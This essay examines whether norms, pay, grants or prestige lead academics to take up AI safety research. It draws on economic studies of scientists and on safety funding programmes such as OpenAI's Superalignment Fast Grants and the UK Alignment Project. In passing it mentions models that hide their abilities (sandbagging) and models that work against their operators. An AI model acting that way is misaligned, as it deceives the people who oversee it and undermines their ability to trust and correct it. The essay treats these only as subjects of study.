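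Some academics would rather broaden what counts as safety research than ask colleagues to join this community. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that tying safety to existential risk can exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it differently. They reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research and found a large amount of practical work on current systems, including robustness and interpretability. This result partly reflects their choice of literature, because peer reviewers favour practical work and more speculative work often appears on forums. Still, the review shows that academics can do a lot of safety research without adopting the community's vocabulary or forecasts.

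*What Is AI Safety?* points out that a definition based on reducing harm would include research on bias and privacy, but safety researchers often describe their field in terms of future catastrophes. The broader definition would let many academics see their own work as part of the field. It could also make the shortage look smaller than it is, since thousands of robustness papers wouldn't show how to contain a model that works against its operators.

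The divide has probably narrowed. Most recent safety papers at the leading conferences have no known link to safety organisations or funders, so their authors seem to work outside the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

### The case for strict norms

Many researchers would say that the norms serve the field well. The people Gates interviewed asked for a specific question and for examples in real systems, and a good scientist should ask for both. Reviewers who insist on a measurable result keep out many papers that nobody could prove wrong, which is especially valuable in a subject where the stakes are high and confident opinions are common. On this view, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* succeeded because it met the field's standards, and alignment researchers who want more colleagues should follow its example.

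The work on safety benchmarks supports this argument. Because other researchers had reported numerical results, Ren and colleagues could show that some supposed progress on safety was mostly progress in capability. They could not have run that check on an essay. But their study also shows that a paper can include the benchmarks reviewers want and still tell us little about safety.

Strict norms also keep out some good research, which is easy to overlook because nobody sees the papers that were never written. Suppose reviewers receive 100 safety papers, 20 of which contain a good idea. They demand results on an established benchmark, which stops 90% of the weak papers and 40% of the good ones. Twelve good papers and eight weak ones get through, so the share of good papers rises from 20% to 60%. The eight good papers that fail are likely to be about problems that have no benchmark yet, and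 those may be the problems that most need attention.

Reviewers could keep much of the benefit, with fewer drawbacks, by asking each author for a precise claim and a description of the evidence that would refute it, instead of a better score than last year's. The student's paper on sandbagging could meet that standard even if hers was the first method anyone had tried.

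## Whether money moves researchers more than prestige does

The main alternative to the norms explanation is that researchers choose their work based on money. AI companies hire people mostly to build more capable products, students train for those jobs, and professors write the proposals that funders are likely to accept. On this view, researchers who support safety research would do it if somebody paid them to, and a good publication record matters mainly because it leads to a good salary.

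Money can reach researchers as personal pay, as research grants, or as access to computing power and jobs, and these may not have the same effect. A grant mostly pays for students, assistants and equipment, so a professor who wins $1m doesn't become much richer. A student can't study large models without chips to run them on, or make a career in a subject where nobody is hiring.

If pay matters most, a moderate bonus for safety work should attract many researchers. If grants matter most, researchers should choose topics that match the calls for proposals. If access to suitable models and jobs matters most, people should take up safety when these appear, even if salaries and grants stay the same. Economists have good evidence on pay and grants, though mostly from the life sciences.

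### What scientists give up to publish

The best-known estimate of how much salary scientists will give up for scientific freedom comes from Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999). Stern collected details of 166 job offers that companies, hospitals, government laboratories and universities had made to 66 biologists looking for long-term jobs. Each biologist had more than one offer, so he could compare the jobs open to the same person.

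Ordinary salary data can hide what scientists give up, because the strongest candidates tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern's basic model was

log(salary) = *a* + *bP*,

where *a* is a separate constant for each biologist, which absorbs how good employers think that person is, and *P* is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't. When he used the same constant for everyone, *b* was 0.03, or practically nothing. With separate constants it was −0.27. Since e^−0.27 is about 0.76, a job that allowed publishing paid about 24% less than one that didn't. For an offer of $60,000, roughly the average in the sample, the same person could have earned about $79,000 by agreeing not to publish.

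This estimate depends on very few offers. More than 90% of the jobs allowed publishing, and Stern had usable salary data for 123 offers, so only about a dozen of those can have prohibited publishing. When he left out university jobs, the pay gap shrank and was only marginally significant.

But Stern found the same trade-off in other ways. Jobs with stronger incentives to publish also paid less, and so did jobs that let biologists continue their earlier research, though differences between types of employer partly explained the second result. He also asked people to rank their offers. Of the 53 who did, 16 (30%) ranked their best-paid offer highest for freedom to choose projects, compared with about 40% if pay and freedom had been unrelated.

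Freedom to choose projects is more relevant to safety than permission to publish. If someone accepts a lower salary to keep choosing their own topics, it will take a large raise to get them to switch. But wanting that freedom isn't quite the same as wanting prestige. A biologist may want to continue her project to impress her colleagues, or because she finds it interesting and would do it even if nobody noticed.

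Individuals also differ widely from the average. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering about what they wanted from their work. Those who preferred a career in industry cared less about independence, publishing and recognition from peers, and more about salary and access to resources. Part of the pay gap between universities and companies therefore reflects differences between the people who choose each. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* estimated that the gap shrinks from 28% to 13% after allowing for such differences.

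Later, Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked over 1,900 doctoral candidates directly about the trade-off between pay and publishing. Some would hardly give up publishing for any amount of money, but more than a third of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who thought themselves very able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to stop publishing. They also wanted higher pay than other candidates even when the job let them publish.

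These results are consistent with Stern's. A company that wants secrecy can hire people who don't mind it, and pays a large premium only if it needs someone who does. I suspect research topics work similarly. A bonus for safety work would first attract people who were almost ready to switch, and attracting each further group would cost more. A small programme could then look cheap per researcher even if the same bonus wouldn't persuade the rest of the field to switch. The researchers who most influence their colleagues' choices might be among the hardest to persuade.

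Career preferences can also change during training. A later study, described in Inside Higher Ed, followed doctoral students at 39 American research universities. The vast majority were interested in an academic career at the start, but that share fell to 55%, and a quarter of the students lost all interest. A student who chose her topic to please future academic colleagues may therefore choose the next one for different reasons.

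### How much funding it takes to change a topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) bears more directly on researchers' choice of topics. It studies special calls for proposals from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists can normally propose any topic to the NIH, but for these calls it reserves money for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Scientists may have to move away from their earlier work to get that money.

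To measure how far each scientist would have to move, Myers used a program that compares the topics in two documents. It gives every topic a weight in each document, multiplies the two weights, and adds up the products to get a similarity score. Rarer topics get larger weights, and a shared topic that is a hundred times as rare as another adds a hundred times as much to the score, other things being equal. Two articles on dengue vaccines therefore score as much more similar than two that both involve monkeys.

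He then looked at which scientists applied to which calls. If people regularly pass over a well-funded call on an unfamiliar subject but apply to a poorer one close to their own work, their choices show how much money they would give up to stay close to it. Closeness mattered far more than the sum on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

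A change of one standard deviation in similarity was worth a fourfold increase in expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the abstract, which put the increase at $1m a year. Together, the two figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year, which would rise to about $1.3m.

Myers illustrates such steps with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Of her possible next projects, the closest to that work is a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, and one at an average distance is a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. If a funding call for the dengue project offered her an expected $330,000 a year (the award multiplied by her chance of winning it), a call for the HIV-relative project would have to offer an expected $1.3m or so a year to be equally attractive. Most outsiders would think the two projects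 almost the same.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4m in funding to change direction by 30%. The funding calls he studied set aside only $2m to $3m each, so even a scientist who was certain to win a call's whole budget would get less than $4m. If she had a one-in-five chance of winning, the award would have to be $20m for her to expect $4m.

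Yet he also notes that changes of 30% are common. Scientists evidently change direction for other reasons, such as a surprising result, a new instrument or boredom, but these figures show that grants are an expensive way to get them to do it.

A scientist who ignores a large grant may lack the skills or equipment for the new subject, rather than care more about prestige. Single pieces of laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, and specialised knowledge takes years to acquire. The subjects of the calls may also be less attractive than average. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, and a gap may exist because few scientists like the subject. That would raise his estimates, but it also makes the calls more like safety funding, which is meant to fill a gap too.

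Money had some effect on the scientists who won it. Myers compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed only because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years. The calls also seem to have attracted more productive scientists, which Myers thinks may more than make up for their extra cost.

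### What carries over to machine learning

The economists mostly studied scientists in biology and medicine, and none of the economists observed researchers choosing between safety and another topic in AI. Some of the obstacles they measured are clearly smaller in machine learning. A researcher who moves from summarising documents to studying how models hide their abilities can keep the same chips, much of the same code and often the same model, so a 30% change in direction should cost far less than $4m.

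A researcher who moves into safety still needs time to learn what others have tried, and risks losing the advantage of being known for her old subject. Neither obstacle depends on laboratory equipment, and both grow with experience, so a doctoral student who hasn't chosen a topic should be much cheaper to attract than a professor with ten years of papers on computer vision. If a funder wants to bring new people into safety, fellowships for beginners will probably work better than grants for established scientists, though beginners will need supervisors.

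A biologist in Stern's sample could earn perhaps a quarter more by giving up publication, while a machine learning researcher who leaves a university for a frontier company can often multiply her salary. A raise that large may persuade researchers who would ignore a 25% premium, but it mainly affects where they work. Within a company, safety and capabilities researchers of similar seniority tend to earn similar amounts, so salary alone gives them little reason to prefer one topic to the other.

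Even if safety and capabilities jobs pay the same, a difference in the number of jobs could still give researchers a financial reason to choose capabilities. In a hypothetical example, both jobs pay $400,000, and a graduate who gets neither earns $150,000. If training in safety gives her a 10% chance of a $400,000 job and training in capabilities gives her a 30% chance, her expected salary is $175,000 with safety training and $225,000 with capabilities training. If safety teams expanded and the chances became equal, this difference of $50,000 a year would disappear without anyone raising salaries.

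Frontier companies keep many of their training methods secret because competitors could copy them, but they publish a good deal of their safety research. A safety team may therefore offer the better combination for a researcher who wants both a high salary and a public record of papers. Money and prestige would then both be reasons to join, so we couldn't tell from her choice which had persuaded her.

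### Safety grants as a test

Several funders have offered money specifically for safety research in recent years, which is a rough test of whether grants change what people study. Open Philanthropy recommended about $15.7m for alignment projects that work with deep learning, with recipients including university researchers such as Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Roger Grosse at Toronto. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation opened a programme on safe learning-enabled systems with about $20m, partly from Open Philanthropy. The programme excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance, an exclusion similar to the one in ESPAI's definition of safety research.

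OpenAI then tried to recruit newcomers openly. In December 2023, it and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10m programme open to applicants with no experience of alignment. Laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could ask for between $100,000 and $2m. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

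The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) puts the programme's acceptance rate below 2%. If the average award was $200,000, which is only a guess, the $10m paid for about 50 awards, and more than 2,500 people or groups applied.

The largest of the newer programmes is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in 2025. It gives projects between £50,000 and £1m, and some can also get computing power and expert support. The fund now exceeds £27m, including about £5.6m from OpenAI. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, the first round paid for 60 projects in eight countries, and the institute planned to open a second in the summer of 2026. Even if the entire £27m had gone to those 60 projects, the average grant would have been only £450,000.

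The Alignment Project's subjects include cryptography, game theory, cognitive science and computational complexity theory. This seems sensible given Myers's results. A cryptographer may not retrain as a language model researcher for £450,000, but she might apply methods she already knows to a problem in alignment. But outsiders will then find it harder to tell whether she has changed her research or only described it differently.

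Thousands of applications would show that many researchers are willing to propose safety work when there is money for it, but they wouldn't show that many are willing to change topic. OpenAI asked for short applications, and with a 2% chance of success, applying for a $150,000 fellowship is worth $3,000 on average. That's a reasonable return on a weekend's writing, even for someone who plans to continue her old project if she is rejected. Some applicants will also have relabelled their existing work, and others will have worked on safety for years.

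The Oxford award illustrates the problem, because OpenAI's money doesn't seem to have drawn a researcher away from another subject. The award supports Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student who studies the internal reasoning of language models, and his existing research agenda formed the core of the proposal. Philip Torr, who leads the project, described it as a contribution to his group's AI safety efforts. The grant may have allowed Venhoff to do more or better work, or spared him from finding another funder.

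It's also too early to know how long any effect will last. Myers's winners drifted back after four to five years, and OpenAI announced its grants less than three years ago. OpenAI asked recipients for a short email every quarter and for public results at the end. These will show whether recipients did the work, but not what they studied afterwards. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, about five months after announcing the programme, so a student who changed topic for a one-year fellowship couldn't count on the same team to fund a second.

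A better test would follow applicants who narrowly lost as well as those who won. If OpenAI gave researchers its scores, they could compare the 50 weakest winners with the 50 strongest losers, who should have been about equally keen on safety when they applied. Three years later, they could check how many in each group were still publishing on safety. With groups this small, only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more would be easy to detect. The Alignment Project could add its own applicants to enlarge the groups.

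These grants don't explain most of the growth in safety papers. Safety papers at the leading conferences jumped in 2024, when the winners of OpenAI's grants had hardly begun to spend the money, and few of the 2026 papers had a known link to safety organisations or funders. The list used to find those links may leave out some sources of money, and an academic can pay for a safety paper from a general grant. Still, such links should have been much more common if special funding were the main reason for the growth.

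Access to capable models fits the timing better, and many safety projects on smaller models don't need much hardware. If one high-end chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the $75,000 for research costs in OpenAI's fellowship buys 37,500 hours, enough to run four chips all year. That is plenty for many interpretability experiments but far too little to train anything like a frontier model. Free models may therefore have done more for safety research than any of the grants, even though their makers didn't pay researchers to change topic.

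### Why prestige and pay are hard to separate

Stern's biologists gave up salary to publish, perhaps because they valued recognition more than money, or because they expected publications to lead to better-paid jobs. Suppose one of them accepts $60,000 instead of $79,000 and publishes for three years, which costs her $57,000. If her papers then get her a job that pays $30,000 a year more than she could otherwise have earned, she recovers the loss in less than two years, so she would have made the same choice even if she cared only about lifetime earnings.

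Stern knew about this problem and tried to control for it. He controlled for how much each job would help the person's career in his analysis of rankings, and for promotion prospects and stock options in his analysis of salaries. These controls help, but a new graduate's guess about her prospects is a crude measure of what she expects to earn over thirty years.

For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in several industrial jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. The scientists valued publishing for different reasons, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. Sauermann and Roach point out that these reasons matter to employers, because someone who accepts less pay out of a belief in open science may stay for years, while someone who wants to impress other employers may soon ask for a raise or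 leave.

Grants also make the two motives hard to separate, because winning one is an honour as well as a source of money. Oxford put "prestigious" in the headline of its grant announcement and mentioned the acceptance rate, which was below 2%, before describing the research. Colleagues can see from that rate that the winners beat many other applicants, though it has no bearing on how many chips or students the money will pay for. If a professor moves into alignment after winning such a grant, either the money or the honour might explain the move.

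Competition for prestige can also be partly competition for funds. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a representative sample of American academics how an imaginary grant, whose size and length varied at random, would change their research. Larger and longer grants made them less concerned with speed. Myers and Tham think much of the racing among scientists is for resources, because more money shouldn't slow them down if they raced only for the glory of being first. Longer grants also made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Junior researchers may therefore need a secure job before a generous grant would persuade them to try an unfamiliar safety topic.

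Samuel Bowman's career shows how closely these motives can be connected. He was a language researcher at New York University when he received an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, and he later joined Anthropic to work on safety. He could have been attracted by the subject, the funding, the salary, the access to frontier models or the respect of colleagues who took safety seriously, and his career would look much the same from outside in each case.

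To separate money from recognition, an experiment has to vary them independently. AI Impacts, for example, could show each respondent one imaginary grant for a safety project, chosen at random from four versions. The grant would be worth either $200,000 or $400,000, and the funder would either name the winners at a leading conference or keep their names private. Respondents would say whether they would put aside their current project to accept it. The answers might look like this (the numbers are invented):

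| Size of grant | Winners' names kept private | Winners named at a leading conference |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 20% | 32% |
| $400,000 | 25% | 37% |

Here doubling the money adds five percentage points, and public recognition adds twelve. If each further doubling also added five points, a private grant would have to be a little over $1m, or 2.4 doublings, to match the effect of recognition. The survey would need about 2,600 answers to detect the five-point difference reliably, nearly as many as the whole 2023 round of ESPAI received.

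Half of the respondents should see the same offers for an unfamiliar topic unrelated to safety. If they turned those down as often as the other half turned down the safety offers, the obstacle would be the difficulty of changing topic rather than anything about safety.

Recognition might still appeal to people because they expect it to raise their future pay. To test this, the survey could ask some respondents to assume a guaranteed fixed salary for the next ten years, whatever they achieve. If the effect of recognition then fell from twelve points to four, about two-thirds of it would have come from expected earnings. Tenured professors close to retirement would be another useful comparison, since they have less to gain financially from a better reputation.

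People may not do what they say in a survey, and stated interest in alignment didn't predict action among the researchers Gates interviewed. A funder could run a more convincing version with real grants. It would tell all applicants about the lottery, then choose at random, from a group of equally good proposals, which winners got more money and which received a public award. It should then track what the winners publish for at least five years, because most of the change Myers measured had disappeared by then.
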